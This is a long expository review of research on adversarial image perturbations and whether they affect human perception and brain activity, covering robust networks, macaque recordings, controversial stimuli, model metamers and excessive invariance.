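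Firestone also objected that the researchers chose the foils by eye, so other people could be expected to favor them too. That is a good explanation of the below-chance score in Experiment 5. But the score is still evidence against the idea that people see the images as the network classifies them, because a person who saw a volcano in the orange curve would not be drawn to "table lamp".

He accepted the chance-level result for the images that looked like static in Experiment 4, but attributed it to the limits of eyesight rather than to a difference in how people and networks classify objects. That may be right for fine static, but it can't explain the results of Experiments 1 and 2, where people could see the shapes and colours clearly.

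### Brain responses to perturbed pictures

A perturbation might affect people's brain activity without changing their answers, so some researchers have looked for its effects with brain scans. In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (2018), Zhang, Duan and colleagues scanned three people, one of them an author, while they looked at 120 images. Forty were ordinary photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly. Another forty were the same photographs with perturbations that made AlexNet more than 99% confident of a wrong class. The last forty looked like noise to people, but AlexNet gave them the same labels as the original photographs.

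In each of five visual areas, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the brain's responses differed between every pair of original photographs, every pair of perturbed photographs and every pair of noise images. They then compared the three patterns of differences. In all five areas, the pattern for the perturbed photographs was much closer to the originals' pattern than the noise images' pattern was. Brain responses therefore matched what people say they see. The layers inside AlexNet mostly showed the same result. The noise images were closer to the originals than the perturbed photographs were only at the output, in line with the labels AlexNet gave.

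The experiment couldn't show that the brain ignores adversarial perturbations, although its result is sometimes taken as evidence of this. A perturbed image of a dog is nearly identical to the original, pixel by pixel, so we would expect similar brain responses whether or not the brain also registers a trace of the target class. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the responses had shifted towards that class.

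Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned the brains of 14 people and compared perturbed pictures with pictures containing ordinary random noise. They found a small but significant difference in the brain's response patterns to the two, and no loss of accuracy in a task where people judged whether successive pictures were both animate or both inanimate. The difference suggests that the visual system doesn't treat a perturbation as just more noise. The accuracy result is less informative, because every perturbation was designed to make a network label the picture "gibbon". Half the pictures showed human or animal faces, and for those the right answer would have stayed the same even if people had seen a gibbon.

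Some networks predict brain activity very accurately for ordinary photographs. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) tested whether tiny changes to an image could disrupt such predictions. For a brain area that responds to faces, a change too small for people to detect could push the predicted response to a face far outside its normal range, while the same noise, shuffled, had almost no effect. Perturbations made for one ordinary network often failed on others that predicted the brain equally well. Nobody has yet scanned people looking at these images, so the brain's real response is unknown. But when several models differ on which tiny changes matter, most of them must be wrong about the brain, even if they all predict its response to photographs well.

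### What a small but reliable bias supports

The two-point lean is enough to reject the view that people are completely insensitive to these perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy or naturally varying pictures will have adversarial examples, so it would not be remarkable for people to have some. The argument does not imply that people and networks should have the same ones, yet in Experiment 4 people's answers changed with the question in the way the networks predicted.

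It is unclear how specific this shared sensitivity is. All four pairs in Experiment 4 set an animal against a manufactured object: sheep against chair, dog against bottle, cat against truck and elephant against clock. People could produce the whole effect by noticing only a hint of fur in one version or straight lines in the other, without registering anything specific to cats. The 2018 experiment did use close pairs such as cat and dog, but its perturbation limit was 16 times the smallest one here. Because similar foils affected agreement on fooling images, the obvious next experiment is to set cat against dog at ε = 2. The newer human tests address other questions. For example, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports attempts to steer individual people's choices with ambiguous images, which have no single dominant object to compete with the new signal.

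The size of the effect also matters for the worry that someone could use such perturbations to manipulate people. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments, raises this worry in a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, as a reason to take highly targeted manipulation by AI more seriously. A weak effect on each person could add up over millions of viewers. But the participants in these experiments had to compare two pictures and answer a question about them, rather than just seeing a picture in passing. The 2023 paper also leaves open whether a perturbation could make a politician's face look more trustworthy.

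People can also guess a machine's label without seeing the image as the object it names. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. They suggest that a classifier can't express this difference because it must always pick the best label from its list, and that their participants were in the same position. If so, a match between a person and the classifier shows that both chose the label as the best one available, even if it fit poorly. Asking "What is this?" instead of "What did the machine say?" barely changed agreement, probably because people still had to pick from the same 48 labels.

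One remedy is to let people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test of heavily perturbed pictures with a "Cannot tell" button beside the class labels, to separate recognition from lucky guesses. If Experiment 4 of Veerabadran and colleagues had included this button, people who felt they were choosing arbitrarily would probably have pressed it often, and the bias would have been much harder to detect. Forced choice is a good way to detect weak sensitivity, but it can't show that anyone saw a cat in the picture.

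## Do perturbations made for robust networks change what people see?

Perturbations made for robust networks can change what people see so much that they usually name a different animal. Some perturbations of about the same overall size, made for an ordinary network, barely affect people. Someone who calls an altered dog a bird may not be making a mistake, because the altered picture may really show a bird.

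### Gradients that people can interpret

The first sign came from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which displayed the loss gradient as an image so that the pixels with the most influence on the answer stood out. An ordinary network's gradient looks like static to a person, while a robust network's picks out recognisable parts of the picture, such as the edges of an animal. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a similar difference between perturbations. A picture perturbed to fool an ordinary network looks like a noisy copy of the original, while one perturbed to fool a robust network tends to show visible features of the wrong class.

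Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that people ignore tiny pixel changes and adversarial training makes a network ignore them too, so a robust network should be closer to human vision. But ignoring some of the same changes as people doesn't determine which features the network responds to, and these could differ from the ones people use.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, filled part of this gap with a geometric argument. The argument treats photographs as lying on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images (the "data manifold"). A small change to a photograph can lead along the surface, to another plausible photograph, or off it, to something that no camera would produce. One can therefore split the gradient g of a class score into a part that lies along the surface and a part that points off it,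 g_off. A tiny change u alters the score by about g · u. If u is random noise of equal strength in every direction, its average squared effect is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so:

(average squared effect of the off-surface noise) / (average squared effect of all the noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

If a network hardly reacts to off-surface noise, the left side is close to zero, and almost all of the gradient must lie along the surface. A small step along the gradient then leads from one plausible photograph to another. The gradient wouldn't line up with the surface by chance. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that photographs of a category vary in only about 20 of the 150,528 possible directions. If so, a gradient pointing in a random direction would have only about 0.013% of its squared length along the surface.

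Srinivas and colleagues explain why adversarial training, which penalises sensitivity in every direction equally, should remove mainly the off-surface kind. The network also has to classify photographs correctly, which requires some sensitivity along the surface. Sensitivity off the surface doesn't help with this, so losing it has little effect on accuracy. Too much robustness suppresses the useful sensitivity as well. In their experiments, networks with intermediate robustness had the gradients most like those of an image-generating network.

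They also used that comparison with an image-generating network to measure whether gradients would make sense to people. No people took part, and the link between lying along the surface and looking meaningful remains a hypothesis. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* had already noted in 2020 that claims about robust networks and human vision rested mostly on visualisations, and that no in-depth study existed.

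### Choosing among nine animals

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. One was ordinary, and the other three were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers showed the pictures to 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern. People then clicked one of nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The buttons changed places on every trial, and people had no time limit. Each session also included a few plain circles and triangles, which the researchers used to estimate how often a person clicked at random and to correct the results.

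In the first test, the attack only had to move the network away from the right answer. With perturbations of ℓ2 size 30 from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had very little effect.

Gaziv and colleagues also tested whether perturbations could steer people towards a chosen category, because the 90% figure alone could mean that the perturbation had ruined the picture. Someone clicking one of nine buttons at random would miss the original category 89% of the time. In the targeted test, they perturbed each picture towards each of the other eight categories. At the same budget of 30, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, whereas ruined pictures would lead to random clicking and a rate of about 11%. Perturbations from the ordinary network did not steer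 people towards the target, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target category within the same budget.

The effect did not depend much on the starting picture. The success rate was 51% for pictures of the same nine animals from another source and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. The method also worked, though less well, for nine new animal categories that the network had no output for. For these, the researchers averaged the network's internal responses to 60 photographs of the new animal and perturbed the starting picture until the network's internal response to it came close to that average.

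A budget of 30 is hard to compare with the earlier budgets, which limited the change to each pixel value. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture, an ℓ2 change of 30 is 30/√150,528, or about 0.077 per value, which is about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. The largest budget in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues was 16 steps, on 256-by-256 pictures. Changing every value by 16 steps gives an ℓ2 size of about 28, so the two budgets are similar in overall size, although the perturbations from ordinary networks only made people lean slightly towards the target when comparing two pictures. However, an ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change. If it all falls on a quarter of the picture, the values there can change by about 40 steps, which is enough to draw clearly visible shapes.

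That comparison is rough because the tasks and norms differ. The ordinary network in the 2023 experiment allows a cleaner one, because it had the same architecture as the robust networks and people saw its perturbations in the same task at the same ℓ2 budgets. The difference in human responses must therefore come from adversarial training.

Among the networks trained at budgets of 1, 3 and 10, the one trained at 3 produced the perturbations that steered people most efficiently. Perturbations from the network trained at 10 were slightly less efficient, and those from the network trained at 1 had much less effect. People began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at an ℓ2 size of about 9 with the network trained at 3, about 11 with the one trained at 10, and about 47 when the researchers blended in a real photograph. People rarely choose a wrong animal on unperturbed pictures, so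 10% is already an effect. The advantage of the middle budget agrees with the peak at intermediate robustness that Srinivas and colleagues found without human participants.

Gaziv and colleagues also measured how far people still differ from robust networks. They compared people with a second network that had the same architecture and training as the one used to compute the perturbations, but a different random starting point. Using the original network would have been unfair, because the attack had access to its gradient but not to people's. For robust networks, the perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as the second network's. The gap was far larger for ordinary networks, where small perturbations disrupted the second network but hardly changed people's answers.

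### Illusions or pictures of something else?

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "wormholes" because they connect distant categories by a short route through the space of images. They describe the human responses as previously undetected "bugs" in visual processing. On this view, people's sense of what a picture shows is much less stable than researchers had thought.

However, calling something an illusion or a bug implies that people have got something wrong. We can check with a ruler that two lines are equal even if they look unequal. But when a photograph of a dog is altered towards "bird", "dog" counts as the right answer only because the photograph originally showed a dog. If the altered animals are like the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer fitted their labels in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, many of the answers that count as disruptions correctly describe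 the altered pictures.

Two of the results of Gaziv and colleagues support this reading. The disruption was about the same whether people saw the picture for 100 milliseconds or 800, whereas a misreading caused by a hurried glance should become less common with more time. They also started some perturbations from random noise instead of a photograph, and people named the intended animal 70% of the time. A noise picture contains no animal for people to misperceive, so in those cases the network had simply drawn something that they recognised. (The drawings were unconvincing for some of the target animals.)

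The main argument on the other side is that the change is small. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by an ℓ2 distance of about 130, more than four times the budget. But much of that distance comes from backgrounds, lighting and the position of the animal, which have little to do with its category. Blending in a real bird photograph uses most of the budget on such differences, while a robust network's gradient can direct nearly all of it to features that distinguish birds from dogs. There was also no strong evidence that people's perception would be stable at this budget. Gaziv and colleagues used random noise to estimate the range in which it was supposed to be stable, and random changes mostly cancel out, as the coin-flip calculation in the first section showed.

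The altered pictures are therefore better evidence about robust networks than about any hidden weakness in people. If such a small change, made using a robust network, can make people see a dog as a bird, the network must be sensitive to much of what people use to tell the two apart. This is stronger evidence of shared sensitivity than the two-point lean in the earlier experiments, and it covers both close pairs like cat and dog and distant ones like dog and insect.

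This result doesn't show that people's categories match the networks'. People had no button for "both" or "neither", so someone who saw a dog with feathers still had to choose one animal. Gaziv and colleagues perturbed some pictures toward two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and found that people could recognise features of each. A direct test would give people unlimited time and ask whether the dog is still there. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies that found robust networks also differ from people in which pictures they get wrong.

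### Recordings from the visual cortex

If robust networks respond to the same features as people, perturbations made for these networks should also affect the brain as the networks predict. Researchers have tested this in macaques, whose visual system resembles ours. Most of the recordings come from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition.

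In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared 21 recording sites in one monkey's IT cortex with single units in the last layer before a network's output. They defined the sensitivity of a site or unit as:

s(ε) = the average, over pictures x, of [the maximum of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε]

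Here r is the response. Dividing s by the usual spread of the site's responses to unaltered pictures put spikes per second and a network's arbitrary units on the same scale.

The maximum effect is easy to approximate for a network but very hard to approximate for a brain. Guo and colleagues fitted a robust network to the monkey's responses, used it to design perturbations, showed them to the monkey, and refitted the network to the results. They repeated this over six days. For the smallest perturbations, limited to an ℓ2 size of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

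By the end, the IT sites were still about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust networks. The true gap between the IT sites and the robust networks must be at least this large, because the attacks on the networks used their exact gradients, while the attacks on the monkey used an imperfect model. A change of size 1 is barely noticeable to people and is smaller than turning one pixel from black to white, which is a change of size √3, or about 1.73. So the common belief that the brain's responses are much more stable than those of any artificial network is probably wrong, although the evidence comes from a small number of sites in one animal.

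The perturbations could also override a site's usual preferences. One site normally responded weakly to dogs, but a change of size 2.5 made it respond to a dog picture as strongly as to pictures from its preferred category. At size 10, perturbed pictures from the least-preferred categories produced an average of 310 spikes per second across 17 sites, compared with 216 for the most-preferred categories. Yet these pictures usually didn't look like the preferred categories. Because a perturbation can greatly change a neuron's response without a matching change in what the picture appears to show, neural sensitivity is weaker evidence about perception than the nine-animal answers.

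Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control several neural sites independently. On the first day of each experiment they recorded responses to natural pictures, usually from about ten sites, and overnight they fitted a robust network to those responses. The next day they showed new pictures, perturbed to raise the activity of chosen sites while leaving the others unchanged. Across experiments in three macaques, activity moved in the intended direction by about 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response, and a site's usual range covers about four. The intended changes were about 2.6 times as large as the unintended ones.

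The network predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed. The shortfall might mean that the network differs from the brain, or it might come from errors in matching the network's units to the recorded sites. To check, the researchers replaced the monkeys' recorded sites with simulated ones taken from the network itself. Precision still dropped fivefold from the predicted level, so imperfect matching could explain much of the shortfall.

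These perturbations looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same visible scene. If so, an experimenter could change the neurons' activity without changing what the animal sees. The researchers did not test what the monkeys perceived, and nobody yet knows how much of the altered activity affects perception.

Models of the human brain provide related evidence. McNeal and Ratan Murty, whose work on fragile predictions the previous section described, fitted networks to brain scans of four people and enlarged each perturbation until it had a fixed effect on the predicted brain response. At that size, perturbations from robust networks made visible changes that suited the brain area. For an area that responds to faces, they made the picture more or less face-like, and for an area that responds to scenes, they turned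 people into parts of the background. They also worked fairly well on other networks. Perturbations from ordinary networks showed nothing recognisable, partly because a much smaller change was enough to produce the same predicted effect. These results concern predicted responses and still need to be tested on real brains.

### Good predictions without control

*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of that test using recordings from macaque neurons. The researchers fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one to the responses of IT neurons in areas that respond more strongly to faces. Both networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, designed to move a neuron's firing in equal steps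 from low to high.

Across five sites, the average correlation between the intended and measured responses was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary network. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The researchers also made images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression, and only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. The robust network's images tended to emphasise the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's images changed local texture such as hair and fur.

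The result holds for more than one architecture. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger set of experiments with five macaques and ten networks, in which robust versions of both ResNet and a vision transformer consistently controlled neurons as intended. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), by many of the same researchers, notes that hundreds of models predict visual responses equally well. Researchers had long ranked models of the brain by how well they matched responses to ordinary photographs, but that measure could not reveal differences in how well the models control neurons.

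*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict a neuron's response well but control it badly. The prediction depends on w · x, where x lists the features of a picture and w gives the weight of each one. Controlling the neuron requires changing the picture in the direction of w. Fine detail varies little across natural photographs, so a model can give it a large, mistaken weight and still predict well.

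Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature *a*, and the fitted model predicts *a* + 5*b*, where *b* is a fine-grained feature that the neuron ignores. If, in photographs, *b* varies independently of *a* and only a hundredth as much, the model's predictions will still correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.999. But the most efficient way to raise the prediction is to change *b* five times as much as *a*. This raises the prediction by 1 + 5 × 5 = 26 units for every unit that the neuron's response rises. This is the same problem that Srinivas and colleagues described for gradients, because the extra weight on *b* points away from the surface on which photographs lie.

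The theory also explains why some models in Wang and colleagues' study couldn't control neurons with their own images but could still predict which images from other models would work. In the example, the faulty model accurately predicts the response to an image that changes only a, because b stays the same. Such a model has captured what the neuron responds to, but it also responds strongly to detail that the neuron ignores. If the same is true of ordinary classifiers and people, it would explain why perturbations from ordinary networks affect people only slightly. Most of the change would be in detail that people ignore, and only a small part in features that they share with the network.

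## Do people and models draw category boundaries in the same places?

People and models agree closely about ordinary photographs, but researchers who search for images they disagree on find many, even with robust networks. Perturbations made for robust networks can also make people see a picture of a dog as a bird. These findings are compatible because two systems can respond to the same features but weigh them differently.

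Suppose that people and a network both tell birds from dogs by two features, the animal's outline *a* and its surface texture *b*. Positive values suggest a bird and negative values a dog. People classify an image as a bird when 3*a* + *b* is above zero, and the network does when *a* + 3*b* is above zero. The most efficient way to push the network towards "bird" is to increase *b* three times as much as *a*. This also pushes people towards "bird", 60% as much as the most effective change of the same size would, so perturbations made for this network would transfer well. But an image with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, such as a bird's outline filled with fur, scores 2 for people and −2 for the network, so people would classify it as a bird and the network would classify it as a dog. If images were spread evenly in all directions around zero, people and the network would disagree on about 30% of them.

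This disagreement is hard to see in photographs, because an animal with a bird's outline nearly always has feathers too. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a starker case, in which owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could then learn to separate pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, and it would match people's labels on most photographs without using any of the features that people use.

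Adversarial training doesn't remove the problem, because it constrains the network's answers only within a small distance of the training photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) that it gives no direct guidance about where the category boundaries should lie beyond that distance.

### Images designed to divide two models

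If two models confidently put an image in different classes, at least one of them must be wrong. Golan and colleagues call such an image a controversial stimulus. People who classify it can't agree with both models, so their answers always count against at least one. Researchers don't need to know the right answer before people classify the image. The method also avoids the assumption, common in ordinary attacks, that a small change never alters what a picture shows.

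To make a controversial stimulus, one picks class A for the first model and class B for the second, and searches for the image x that maximises:

c(x) = min{p₁(A | x), p₂(B | x)}

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign. Because the score is the smaller of the two, it is high only when both models are confident. Golan and colleagues let their models report several classes, or none, in one image, so they added two terms to ensure that the first model did not also detect B and the second did not also detect A. They started from random static and adjusted the image along the gradient of the score.

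They first compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits. Thirty people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, people usually couldn't make out any digit, so neither model matched their judgments. When one had been adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget, some images contained traces of a readable digit, which tended to match that model's classification.

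The second experiment compared seven classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs with 60 people. The model that best predicted people's ratings had learned which images are probable as well as how to classify them. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of every ordinary network. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling, which Golan and colleagues estimated by predicting each person's ratings from the average of everyone else's. On unaltered photographs, the best predictor was an ordinary network that came fourth overall.

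These images had a weakness as a test of category boundaries, because people often saw no object in them when both models were robust. People and models do differ here, but classifiers are trained to separate cats from horses, and usually not to separate either from meaningless shapes. A more direct test needs images in which people see an object.

### Four robust networks and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues designed a test of that kind. They made their images with BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet that turns a list of 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. They searched over those numbers, and over mixtures of two classes, instead of changing pixels directly. The aim was to minimise:

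L = −log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

The loss approaches zero only when both probabilities approach one. The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries a batch of 22 candidates, shifts towards the ones with the lowest loss and repeats. It uses only the models' outputs, so misleading gradients don't protect a network against it.

All four target networks were adversarially trained on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Two were convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were attention-based (ViT-B and Swin-L). The eight classes were four animals (a bird, a frog, a dog and a lion) and four vehicles, including a container ship and a race car. Reznik and colleagues kept the three most controversial images for each pair of networks and each ordered pair of classes, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

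Each of the 60 people judged 168 images with no time limit. They chose between the two classes the networks had reported, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

| What predicted a person's answer | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four target networks | Made to divide it from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four target networks | Made to divide two other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
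| 17 further robust networks (average) | All | 67.3% |
| Another person | All | 81.3% |
| The majority of the nine other people | All | 85.9% |

On the images that targeted them, all four networks matched people's answers about half the time. People were not guessing, because the majority answer of the other nine people matched each person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time on the same images. The networks did no better when all ten people agreed about an image (45.3% to 54.5%) or when a person reported being certain (48.0% to 52.6%). On a measure that also accounts for how confident people and models were, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly (0.10 for ResNet-101 and 0.15 for ConvNeXt-L, on a scale from −1 to 1).

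The score of 50% partly reflects the design. The two networks behind an image gave opposite answers and people had to pick one of them, so every human answer agreed with one network and disagreed with the other. The average over the four networks was therefore bound to be about 50%, even though such a score would normally suggest that the networks' answers were unrelated to people's.

The design did not force each network to score 50% individually. To show this, Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, with enough randomness that the simulated people disagreed with one another as often as the real ones. That network agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the images that targeted it, while the other three would have averaged about 38%. A network that drew its boundaries where people do would therefore have stood out, but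 none of the four did when compared with real people.

Even so, the targeted images can't show how often people and networks disagree in general, because the search selected them for disagreement. Two networks that each matched people on 99% of images could still score 50% if the search found only images from the remaining 1%. The images that targeted other networks give a fairer estimate, and on those the four networks did much better than chance.

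The 17 further networks came from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard and were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with people on 67.3% of images, a little over halfway from chance to the 81.3% agreement between two people. Pairs of these networks agreed with each other about as often, on 67.2% of images. If robust networks shared a non-human way of dividing up these images, they should have agreed with each other more often than that.

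Across the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, accuracy on clean pictures or size. However, a modest correlation could easily go undetected in a sample this small, and all 17 networks were adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget. Gaziv and colleagues used ℓ2 training for the networks whose perturbations steered people so well, and nobody has yet repeated this test on ℓ2-trained networks.

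Unlike in the experiments with digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, people could not reject both labels. More than half of the class pairs combined an animal and a vehicle, so people may sometimes have agreed on a distinction as broad as fur versus metal. This limits what the answers reveal about people's concept of a lion, but it hardly makes the networks' mistakes less serious, since the networks gave the opposite answer with high confidence about half the time.

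### Images that a model treats as the same

Experiments with controversial stimuli compare final answers. Another test is designed to find information that people need but a network discards on the way to its answer. The idea comes from research on colour vision. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the eye has only three types of colour sensor, and each type responds equally to both lights. Psychologists call such pairs metamers and used them to work out how the eye encodes colour.

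Feather and colleagues proposed the equivalent for neural networks in 2019. The fullest results come from Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They gave a network a photograph x and recorded its internal response a(x) at one stage. They then took an image of random static, x′, and changed it step by step, with the network's weights fixed, to minimise:

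‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖

Each later stage depends only on the one before, so two images that produce the same response at one stage also do so at every later stage and get the same label. The match is never perfect, so Feather and colleagues kept an image only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its response was far closer to the original's than the responses to two random photographs usually are to each other.

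They then asked people to classify the metamers rather than judge whether each one looked identical to its photograph, because a network trained only to name objects may reasonably discard details that people use for other purposes. But if the network discards only details that naming objects doesn't require, people should still be able to name the object in the metamer.

People could usually recognise metamers from the early stages of a network. For metamers from the last stages of ten standard vision networks, they scored close to chance when choosing among 16 categories. Many of these images look like static, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs. The results for sound were similar. Late-stage metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words sound like noise, and people could rarely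 pick the right word from a list of 793.

Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found that late-stage metamers of single networks were unrecognisable.

Feather and colleagues found that other vision networks also generally failed to recognise one network's late-stage metamers. Across all the networks and stages, the metamers that people recognised were largely ones that other networks also recognised. Much of the mismatch between a network and people is therefore specific to that network, which fits the low agreement between networks that Reznik and colleagues found.

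Late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier for people to recognise, and easier for other networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size brought no such benefit. For the speech networks, perturbing a simulated output of the inner ear helped more than perturbing the raw sound wave. But people still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than natural images or sounds.

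Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One blurred its internal signals before shrinking them, and the other had a fixed first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The version with blurring produced much more recognisable metamers.

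It makes sense that robustness and passing the metamer test don't always go together. A network is robust if it gives the same answer for images that look the same to people. It passes the metamer test if people give the same answer for images that produce the same response in the network. A network that discarded nearly all the information in its input could be perfectly robust and still fail the metamer test badly. A system that copied its input without processing it would pass the metamer test but would not recognise anything.

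Each person may also have their own blind spots, which nobody can find because nobody can run this search on a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system need not have them. This shows that the peculiarities can be reduced, but people could still have some. Reznik and colleagues offer a better answer with their 17 further networks. The search targeted neither those networks nor any person, so the comparison was fair, and the networks still disagreed with people more than people disagreed with each other.

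In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph to change one feature inside a robust ResNet-50, then asked a person to tell the altered version from the original. They used each answer to decide whether to make the next change larger or smaller. People were less sensitive to changes in early-layer features than in later-layer ones, and the researchers concluded that the early layers match human vision less well.

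Feather and colleagues found the worst mismatch in the late stages, but they measured information that people notice and the network has discarded. A network of this kind can only discard more information from one stage to the next. Kamao and colleagues instead measured how far a feature in the network can change before people notice.

### When the object changes and the answer doesn't

A metamer that looks like static shows that the network accepts too much, but it doesn't show the network confusing two real objects. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced images that do. They built an invertible network, F, which loses no information, so one can recompute the input exactly from its output. Part of the output, *s*, holds the 1,000 class scores. The rest, *n*, holds everything else about the image and plays no part in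 the answer. They took the scores from one image and the rest from another, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(s(x₁), n(x₂))

To a viewer, the result looks like the second image and shows a completely different object from the first, but it gets exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. The invertible network was about as accurate on ImageNet as a standard ResNet-18. A gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, though the scores there matched only approximately.

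Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance and trace it partly to the standard training loss. The loss rewards a network for predicting the label, so once a few features predict it well, the network gains little by using the others, even if people would consider them essential. In the bird example, a network could ignore outline if texture always predicted the label correctly in training.

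Adversarial training can worsen the mismatch between human and model category boundaries. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the object but not the network's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) then measured this effect with human participants in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

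Researchers altered handwritten digits so that people would read them as different digits. An automated method found the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and made the original look more like it without changing any pixel by more than a set amount (the ℓ∞ limit). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images. At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

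When people saw an automated image as a different digit from the original, an undefended network gave the new digit 51% of the time, while five defended networks did so only 8% to 27% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that provably keeps the correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the full set of 100 automated images, that network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

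The proof correctly guarantees that the network will keep answering "3" after any change within the budget. But if one of those changes turns the 3 into a 5, that answer will be wrong.

A smaller budget doesn't fully solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, although random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network that keeps the same label under every change of that size will label the pineapple a goldfinch. A network trained with a budget small enough to exclude the pineapple change may still be fooled by larger changes that leave the goldfinch intact.

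A better distance would avoid this trade-off, but finding one is as hard as the original task. If a distance always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, one could classify any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled example. Anyone with such a distance would therefore already have a classifier with exactly the human boundaries.

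Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such rigid networks do well on ordinary test digits because tidy datasets contain patterns that are very stable but misleading. For example, the number of bright pixels in an image helps to identify an 8 in the standard set of digits, and small changes to the image barely affect that number. But people don't define an 8 by how many bright pixels it has.

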